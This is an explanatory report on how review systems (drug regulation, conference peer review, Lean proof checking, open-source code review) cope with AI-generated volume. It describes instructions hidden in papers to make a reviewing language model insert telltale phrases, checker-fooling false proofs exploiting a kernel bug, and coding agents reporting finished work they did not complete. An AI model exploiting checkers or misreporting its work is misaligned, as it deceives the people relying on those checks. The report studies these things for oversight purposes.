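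The FDA already lets accredited outside organisations review some medical devices before it makes the final decision. The Center thinks a version of this could work for AI products, but concedes that the existing scheme has struggled to deliver consistent reviews or reduce the agency's workload.

### What each test is for

The FDA could also save reviewers' time by no longer asking for evidence that doesn't help them decide. In an August 2026 essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that the agency state which uncertainty each major evidence requirement is meant to resolve. They say the FDA should accept a validated model, laboratory data or a smaller study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial in people when nothing else can.

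Their best example is biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines. Laboratory methods can often compare a copy with the original so precisely that another trial in patients adds little. But for a drug that attacks Alzheimer's disease through a mechanism nobody has tested in people, the main uncertainty is whether changing that mechanism helps patients. Only a trial can settle that, however high the confidence of a model's prediction.

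Epstein and Niazi would require companies to test their models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Reviewers could see the training data, the assumptions and the ways a model can fail. The FDA would keep monitoring drugs after approval.

The principle is sensible, but experts can disagree about how much uncertainty remains, as FDA officials and their outside advisers did over Aduhelm. A written statement of each trial's purpose would at least reveal such disagreements before a company spends years collecting the data. Niazi also develops biological drugs, so he has a professional interest in fewer trials.

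The proposal could also make the surge in applications come sooner, because each trial the FDA waives lets a company apply earlier. Before the agency accepts models in place of trials on a large scale, it will need more people who can tell a good model from a bad one.

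## Peer review of AI-written papers and grant proposals

Drug regulators can hire more reviewers when fee income rises, but scientific peer review depends mostly on unpaid researchers who judge each other's papers in their spare time. The strain on reviewers is easiest to measure in machine learning, where the main conferences review full papers and are often valued as much as journals.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Average growth a year |
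|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 56% |
| AAAI | about 15,000 (2025) | more than 30,000 (2026) | about 100% |
| ICLR, reviewed papers only | 4,833 (2023) | 40,458 (2027) | 70% |

The figures for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) come from its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate that the first round of reviews for the ICLR 2027 papers, which were submitted in 2026, took 188 working years at three hours a review. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that 17,310 reviewers wrote about 90,800 reviews for the main track of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, or just over five each.

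### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Nobody has a reliable figure for AI's share of the growth in submissions. The best evidence on individual researchers is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the preprint study whose figures Naito cites. After their first paper with signs of AI writing, researchers on arXiv produced about 36% more papers than similar researchers who hadn't adopted AI. If every ICML author had gained that much, submissions would have grown 1.36-fold between 2023 and 2026. They grew 3.8-fold, which leaves a factor of 2.8 for other causes, such as more people entering the field and researchers resubmitting rejected papers.

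That comparison probably understates AI's effect today. The preprint data end in June 2024, before AI agents could do much of the coding and experimental work behind a paper. The study also left out the core AI fields so the boom in AI research wouldn't distort its results.

The jump at ICLR gives another rough figure. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that about 26,400 papers would have received reviews in 2027 if the growth of 2023 to 2025 had continued. The actual number was about 14,000 higher. If AI caused all of that excess and none of the earlier growth, its share of the 2027 papers would be about 35%. The first assumption probably makes this estimate too high, and the second probably makes it too low. Arbuzov and colleagues also say they can't use their data to test whether AI caused the jump at all.

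Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, classified only 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions as more than half AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). But text detection can't show whether AI wrote a paper's code or suggested its idea.

### Polished writing no longer signals quality

Reviewers could once treat sophisticated prose as weak evidence that the authors had taken care. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by measuring how complex each preprint's writing was, based on sentence length and syllables per word, and checking whether it later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

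This doesn't mean that AI makes research worse, since researchers with thin results may rely on it more. The detection method also misses AI text that authors have edited heavily, so the papers it flags may come from less careful authors. Either way, reviewers can no longer save time by judging a paper on its prose.

Peer review is missing some faults that a simple check would catch. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and a leading computer security conference in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

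### Do reviewers still pick the best papers?

Arbuzov and colleagues used five years of public ICLR scores to estimate how well the first round of review sorts papers. In their model, each review sees

score = quality + error

where quality means what many independent reviewers of the paper would agree on. If v is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of quality, two reviews of the same paper have a correlation of 1/(1 + v). This fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. They then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average scores.

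| ICLR year | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Accepted papers that fresh reviewers would accept again | Papers in the top 10% that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2025 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

Carelessness among overworked reviewers does not seem to explain the early decline, since their scores for the same paper varied no more in 2025 than in 2023. But the average scores of different papers moved closer together. Clear "accept" ratings fell from 12% of the total to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were just above or just below the acceptance threshold. The share of outstanding papers may have fallen, or reviewers may have become reluctant to praise them.

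Most of the drop in 2027 came from how ICLR collected scores. It had an average of 3.1 reviews per paper by early November, compared with about four in earlier years, and it replaced a six-level rating scale with a four-level one. In the simulation, these two changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 points lost between 2026 and 2027. With so few possible averages, 21% of papers tie at the cutoff, and those accepted from this group are selected at random in the simulation. The senior researchers who make the real decisions can read the reviews and the authors' replies, so the true loss may be smaller.

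Adding reviewers would take a lot of labor for a small improvement. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning to 2026's number of reviews per paper would take another 50 working years of labor and raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

Their alternative is to spend less time on each paper at first. Software would check basic soundness, then 20 submitting authors would rank short summaries of each remaining paper, and only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. In a simulation that accepts a quarter of the papers, giving every paper three full reviews finds 57% of the best quarter. The staged process finds 76% and takes 57% as much expert time. But it assumes that people judge a summary about as accurately as a full paper, which is doubtful if AI can write an impressive summary of weak work.

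Agreement among reviewers isn't good evidence of accuracy either. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers discussed the paper, mostly because reviewers raised low scores. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without adding any information about the papers, agreement rose but the selection of accepted papers got worse. The simulation doesn't show that discussion is useless, because real replies contain information. But at NeurIPS 2021, where two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers, the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after.

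### Reviews written by AI

Pangram estimated that AI wrote 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full, and that more than half showed some sign of AI use. The 21% would be about 16,000 of the 76,139 reviews that ICLR (2026) counted. The same kind of test labelled nearly all the reviews from the 2022 conference, which predated ChatGPT, as human. Detectors often misclassify human-written reviews that AI polished as AI-written, so the 21% could be too high.

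In 2026, ICML tried to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all, and the organisers hid instructions in the papers they received, telling any language model given the file to include two unusual phrases in its answer. The organisers searched the reviews for those phrases and checked each match by hand. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules.

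The trap flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, which excluded the people already caught, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Many blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

If AI reviewing becomes widespread, the number of reviews could overstate how well a paper was checked, because reviewers who consult similar models will probably make some of the same errors.

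### Trials of AI-assisted review

ICLR ran the first large randomised trial of AI feedback to peer reviewers in October and November 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that checked new reviews and sent reviewers private feedback on comments that were vague, rude or already answered in the paper. It cost about 50 cents a review. The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, and 27% of those reviewers revised their text, compared with 9% of a control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words.

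Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result shows the system at its best. In the feedback group, 32.3% of papers were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a real difference wouldn't show that the decisions were better, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

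For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, and that OpenAI donated the computing credits. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code to test the mathematics, and criticised its own draft before finishing the review.

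Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest gap was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and dwelt more on minor points. Only 14% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

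Biswas and colleagues measured error detection by having a language model insert 783 faults into published papers. The AAAI system found 64% of them, and the same kind of model given a single prompt found 43%. The system did best on technical correctness, at 76%, and worst on faults in a paper's significance, at 45%. Human reviewers didn't take the test, and the main results don't count false alarms. A language model also judged whether each review had found the fault, so the test could miss blind spots that the models share.

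Human reviewers might not have scored well. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw. The AAAI pilot can't show whether AI reviews improved acceptance decisions, because every paper got one, which left no control group.

The ICML trial did compare decisions under stricter and looser AI rules. Among papers whose authors would allow limited AI use, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who couldn't use AI and left 15,191 under the looser rules, which let reviewers use AI to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rules, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser rules were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the reviews rated these very slightly better. Length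 may explain part of the difference in ratings, since people in an earlier NeurIPS experiment gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

These results are reassuring about the policy but say less about AI use itself, because so many people broke the rules. In a second part of the trial, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to the two policies and compared their reviews of the same papers. Pangram classed 48% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the looser rules. The data allow the policy to have changed scores by up to about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. If it did so only through that 13-point difference in AI use, the effect on an affected review could be as large as

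0.07 / 0.13 ≈ 0.5 points

The survey suggests a much larger difference in use, 69 points, which would lower the limit to about 0.1. The trial can't settle the question without a better measure of who used AI.

None of these trials shows that AI leads to better decisions. NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that compares unassisted reviewing with two kinds of AI help, but it too relies on senior researchers' ratings of the reviews. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in papers and check whether the final decision changes. The organisers could also send the same papers to two committees, one with AI and one without, though agreement between them wouldn't prove that either was right.

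AI may be more useful before submission. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports on pilots at ICML and a theoretical computer science conference, where authors could get feedback from a Google tool. More than a third of authors at the theory conference found gaps that took over an hour to fix. Reviewers don't have to find gaps that authors have already fixed, but better-looking papers could also encourage people to submit more.

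### Limits on submissions

In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year after receiving more than 40 from one person in a single round. It also said it would refuse proposals largely written by AI. Few researchers had been submitting more than six applications a year, so the cap removes extreme cases but can't stop the total from growing if thousands of people go from two applications to four.

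The cap hurts researchers with poor odds the most. If each application has an independent 10% chance, six applications give a 47% chance of at least one grant, and twelve give 72%. At a 30% chance, the figures are 88% and 99%. Some researchers with poor odds have weak ideas, but others are newcomers without a track record or work in fields that reviewers undervalue.

arXiv chose a limit by type of paper. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting literature reviews and position papers, which argue for a point of view, unless they had already passed peer review. Naito notes that it blamed a surge driven largely by AI-assisted writing. These papers need no new experiment, so AI makes them especially cheap to produce. The rule spares arXiv's moderators but sends the work to journals and conferences that are already short of reviewers. It also delays careful surveys and arguments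 on urgent topics, whoever wrote them.

Conferences have mostly asked authors to share the work of peer review. For 2026, ICLR required anyone on three or more papers to review at least six, and required each paper to have an author who would review at least three. ICML required anyone on four or more papers to take some part in reviewing or organising. According to *Refining the Review Cycle*, NeurIPS has begun withholding the reviews of senior committee members' own papers until those members finish their duties.

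These duties have a major advantage over ordinary hiring because the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. But the ICLR minimum requires the fewest reviews per paper from the most prolific authors. Someone who reviews six papers does two reviews for each of their own if they are on three, but only 0.3 if they are on 20, and co-authors or volunteers have to make up the difference. Reluctant reviewers may also hand the job to AI.

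A paper whose authors have never published in the field adds reviewing work without adding a qualified reviewer. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, and ICLR says that such papers account for much of the recent growth in submissions across machine learning. For 2027, ICLR therefore limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which could lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. If authors didn't withdraw their excess papers, the organisers would reject the excess at random.

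### Protecting attention or shutting out newcomers

Supporters of caps argue that reviewers' time is a shared resource, and that one person's twentieth paper takes attention from someone else's first. Naito adds that a right to submit isn't a right to immediate review. Careful review is particularly important to newcomers, because they can't rely on a famous name if reviewers only skim. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely instead on the authors' reputations and institutions.

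The argument against the limits is that they restrict the people AI has helped most. In the preprint study, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89% after adopting AI, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, depending on the archive. Many in the first group had good work that was slow to write up in a second language. ICLR's one-paper rule is also hardest on teams with no link to an established researcher, and it could encourage them to add one as an author in name only.

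Each argument is right about a different cap. A limit of 20 papers hardly affects newcomers, but it also does little to slow the growth in submissions, since ICML had three authors for every paper in 2026. The one-paper rule does slow growth, but it restricts newcomers. They can still submit one paper, and an acceptance can qualify them to review and lift the restriction. But good papers are often rejected by chance, so one attempt a year is a harsh limit.

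### Which papers a fee or a cap deters

A cap deters an author's next paper after the limit, however good it is. A fee can deter any paper, including the first, if the author thinks it isn't worth the money. Someone who has already finished a paper will submit it if

chance of acceptance × value of acceptance > fee

With a fee of $100 per submission, an author spends an average of $200 per acceptance if half their papers are accepted, and $5,000 if only 2% are. In principle, a fee therefore discourages mass submission of papers with little chance of acceptance much more than it discourages good work.

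Noisy review weakens this effect. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, 22% of accepted papers come from the bottom half by quality, which gives a paper in that half about a 14% chance of acceptance. At $100 per submission, researchers would pay about $700 for each such paper accepted, and many would consider that a good price for something that can help them get a job. A higher fee would deter more weak submissions, but it would also turn away good researchers who have little money, while hardly affecting large laboratories.

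Fees can also pay for reviewing. A fee of $100 a paper would have raised about $4 million for ICLR 2027, or roughly $11 for each hour of first-round review. Paying reviewers $50 an hour would have required a fee of about $460 a paper.

As a compromise, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence introduced a $100 fee in 2026 to support its reviewers, but waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission. This protects most newcomers and makes prolific groups pay. It doesn't limit growth from people who each submit one paper, and a group that invents a new author for every paper could avoid both this fee and a per-author cap. A fee on every paper would be harder to avoid. Conferences could refund it to authors who complete their reviews and waive it for newcomers who aren't yet qualified to review and can't afford to pay.

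## Code review and computer-checked proofs

Peer reviewers have to judge whether a paper matters, which no program can settle. But if someone writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, no matter how careful or honest the author was. Programs can check computer code only in part, by testing some of what it is supposed to do.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and had no version written for people. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 23 working years to read it. The volunteers and engineers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

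### How a small program can check a huge proof

In a formal proof, every step is written out and follows from the basic rules of logic. Lean treats each proof as an object and the statement it proves as that object's type, much as a spreadsheet might label one cell a date and another a number. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When an author applies that function to a proof of A, Lean determines that the result proves B, and rejects it if the author says it proves C.

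A part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a technical guide, explains that the tools for finding proofs can be arbitrarily complicated because they must translate their results into the kernel's simple language. An unreliable AI can therefore make the kernel check bad proofs, but it can't get a false proof accepted unless the kernel has a bug. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own versions and compare the results.

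Until recently, writing formal proofs took far too long for most mathematicians. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long and generated by AI in 11 days. AI has made formal proofs so much faster to write that the machine-checkable share of mathematics, m in the checked-share formula, could come close to 1.

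### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The points where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis in a form equivalent to this:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

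Mathematicians already understand the zeta function's zeros at the negative even numbers. The formal version has to exclude s = 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no value there.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before Alpöge's announcement. It lists four questions to ask about any such proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

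The first is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version, which came from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They wrote it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

The second question is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third is whether the code proves that exact statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's files. Without this step, an author could redefine "zeta function" unnoticed somewhere in 17 million lines and prove an easier statement instead.

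The last question is whether the proof is valid. An author can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. By the evening of the announcement, three other checkers had also accepted it. One of them, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on his university's computers and found no errors in the 175,187 files.

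AI did much of the checking too. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Claude had written con-leche under close human supervision. The verdict came from programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, including checkers that Claude didn't write. Having Claude judge its own argument, as an AI peer reviewer might, would have been a serious weakness. Both mathematicians also published what others need to repeat the work.

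On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to reconsider what they meant. Rubinstein reported the next day that all six kernels he ran had accepted it. At ten seconds a line, a person could read this version in about five working weeks, although following the argument would take much longer.

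### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a statement is the one its author meant to prove. Xena gives a flawed statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake because no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel accepts the proof.

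A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

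The amount of human work therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case, because its statement needed only a few vetted definitions. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry whose formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

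Checking such definitions could create another backlog. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. If thousands of later theorems use a definition that nobody has checked, correcting it could mean redoing all of them.

### When the checker is wrong

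In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and a different fault in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a precise report.

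Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. That was a fair criticism at the time, but a later search with OpenAI's help found more faults in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every one. A second checker is therefore useful, but the usual calculations, which assume that the two checkers err independently, don't apply when an AI can search for a false proof that both accept.

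Lean's developers responded by proving that one checker, con-leche, can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software used to build con-leche could still have faults, so a second version exists in another programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he hasn't seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean unless someone asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive and recommends the strictest checks for them.

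Machine checking has capacity limits too. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of running outside checkers won't work for the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people now propose. But a review body can buy or rent computers much faster than it can train specialists.

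### Correct but not understood

The certificate shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so mathematicians can safely build on it. It doesn't show why the hypothesis is true or whether the method would work on other problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein began a readable guide with the help of three AI systems, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove, and it took some results directly from the Lean files.

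On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written in the ordinary way. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with it. A few years ago, mathematicians would have found Masullo's proof much easier to trust than the one Alpöge announced, because they could read it.

### What software tests miss

Programmers can prove things about code in the same way. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved that for any data under one gigabyte,

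decompress(compress(data)) = data

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. An AI agent ran the program about 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in its own code. It did find a fault in the Lean software that runs the program, and another in the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified. The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because a program that left every file at its original size would satisfy it. Somebody has to think of stating that the files should get smaller.

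Experts make mistakes in specifications too. The security firm Symbolic Software says in its *Cryspen Series* (2026) that it found two errors in another company's formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method, and one in a proof described as complete. This is one side of a bitter dispute, but it shows that a critic would look at the specification rather than the code.

Most software has no proof, so developers run it on sample inputs and compare the results with what they expect. If a bug affects a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that k random tests all miss it is

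(1 − ε)ᵏ

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give the example of a bug that affects one input in 10,000. A thousand random tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 30,000. Good programmers do better by testing the cases most likely to fail, but they have to think of those cases first. A standard search routine in the Java programming language failed on very large lists for nearly a decade because nobody had tested it on one.

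When researchers added more tests to a well-known set of programming problems, about a third of the AI solutions that had passed turned out to be wrong. An agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence of correct code than passing tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them.

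Proofs could close this gap, but the models that Amrollahi and colleagues tested often couldn't produce them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed all the tests on 142 of 189 small tasks, but it could prove only 29 of those programs correct and did not prove any of the others wrong. AI has become far better at formal proof since then, so writing the specification may soon be harder than proving that the code meets it.

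### Who reads the agents' code?

On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a programmer or AI agent proposes a change in a "pull request", and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests. Maintainers may still have reviewed some of these, since they can read a small change and accept it without commenting.

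*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at whether changes received any visible review. The table covers projects that accept some changes without visible review.

| Author and type of change | Accepted without visible review |
|---|---|
| Agent, tests | 69% |
| Agent, reorganising existing code | 41% |
| Agent, bug fixes | 25% |
| Human, all types | 8% to 14% |

Maintainers seem to give most of their attention to changes that could break something. That is sensible except for tests, because if an agent writes a weak test and nobody reads it, every later change that passes the test looks safer than it is. The study also found that review of agents' changes was becoming more common. Its data come from public projects, and companies may do more or less checking in private.

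There is less evidence on what happens to the code afterwards. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites work that links agents to more complex code, which would make each later review slower. But more complex code doesn't necessarily have more defects, and the link may exist because agents get more complicated jobs.

AI can also review the changes. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, 2026) studied 7,416 comments by review bots on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. The comments were generally clear and concise but only moderately relevant to the code. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve, and their comments were worse on average. The bots may not have caused the delay, since difficult changes probably attract more comments and take longer to resolve. But comment quality was not meaningfully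 linked to whether maintainers accepted a change or how quickly they decided, so it isn't clear that the bots helped either.

False alarms matter a lot in code review because most changes are fine. Suppose 5 in 100 changes contain a serious bug, and a tool catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the good changes. For every 100 changes, it raises 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about 70% of its warnings waste a reviewer's time. A reviewer who learns to ignore the warnings will also miss real bugs.

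### Security reports nobody asked for

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had this problem with reports from people. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to anyone who found a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports looked like worthless AI output and only about 5% described a real flaw. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours reading reports for every genuine flaw:

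20 reports × 3 people × 0.5 hours = 30 hours

Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. This removed the main reason to send in guesses, but it also meant no longer paying the researchers who had done real work. A milder rule would have required each report to include a short program that triggers the flaw, since maintainers can run it in minutes and AI can't make one that works for a flaw that doesn't exist.

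AI had already begun to find real faults in curl. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a list of possible bugs found by AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. During 2026, Stenberg's complaint shifted from the number of bad reports to the number of good ones. Good reports are more valuable but harder to handle, because the project can't safely filter them out and someone has to write, check and release a fix for each one.

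The same work then reaches the National Vulnerability Database, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds details such as severity and affected products to publicly reported flaws. NIST fell badly behind in early 2024. It said submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse them all. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses.

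NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that reported the flaw had already supplied one. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but that organisation is often the software's maker, which has a reason to make its own flaws sound minor.

### Writing down what the work must do

Review can keep up with AI to the extent that people can specify what the work has to do. A line or two of Mathlib states what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must establish, and a computer can check the proof against that statement, so 17 million lines of proof need no more human judgment than 76,000. Reviewers have to judge case by case whether a feature is what customers need or whether code will be easy to change next year, because no such formal statement exists for either.

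Sometimes one requirement covers a whole class of work. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from another proof language into Lean. The developers defined once what it means for a translation to preserve the original meaning, and a program checked every translation against that definition. They estimate that this took about two days of human work instead of 2.75 years.

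A similar approach might suit changes that reorganise code. When agents wrote such changes, 41% were merged without visible review. These changes are supposed to leave the program's behaviour exactly as it was, which a computer can in principle check. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for whole batches of changes rather than for each approval. This would make most sense where that person can also write the rule that every change in the batch must satisfy. Reviewers would then have more time for the tests and new features that no such rule covers.

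## How AI companies review the work of their own agents

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. They also do most of the reviewing themselves, so the reviewers have the same employer as the people who want the work finished. Because agents produce more than people can read, other AI systems now do much of the checking.

### What AI does and what people still decide

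As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks is also somewhat high.

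People still choose most of the goals. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on the open problem of how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak model alone, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people couldn't have learned this from a high score on the original problem.

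AI is also taking over some of the decisions about what to try next in research. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, without showing them what happened later. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. By September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

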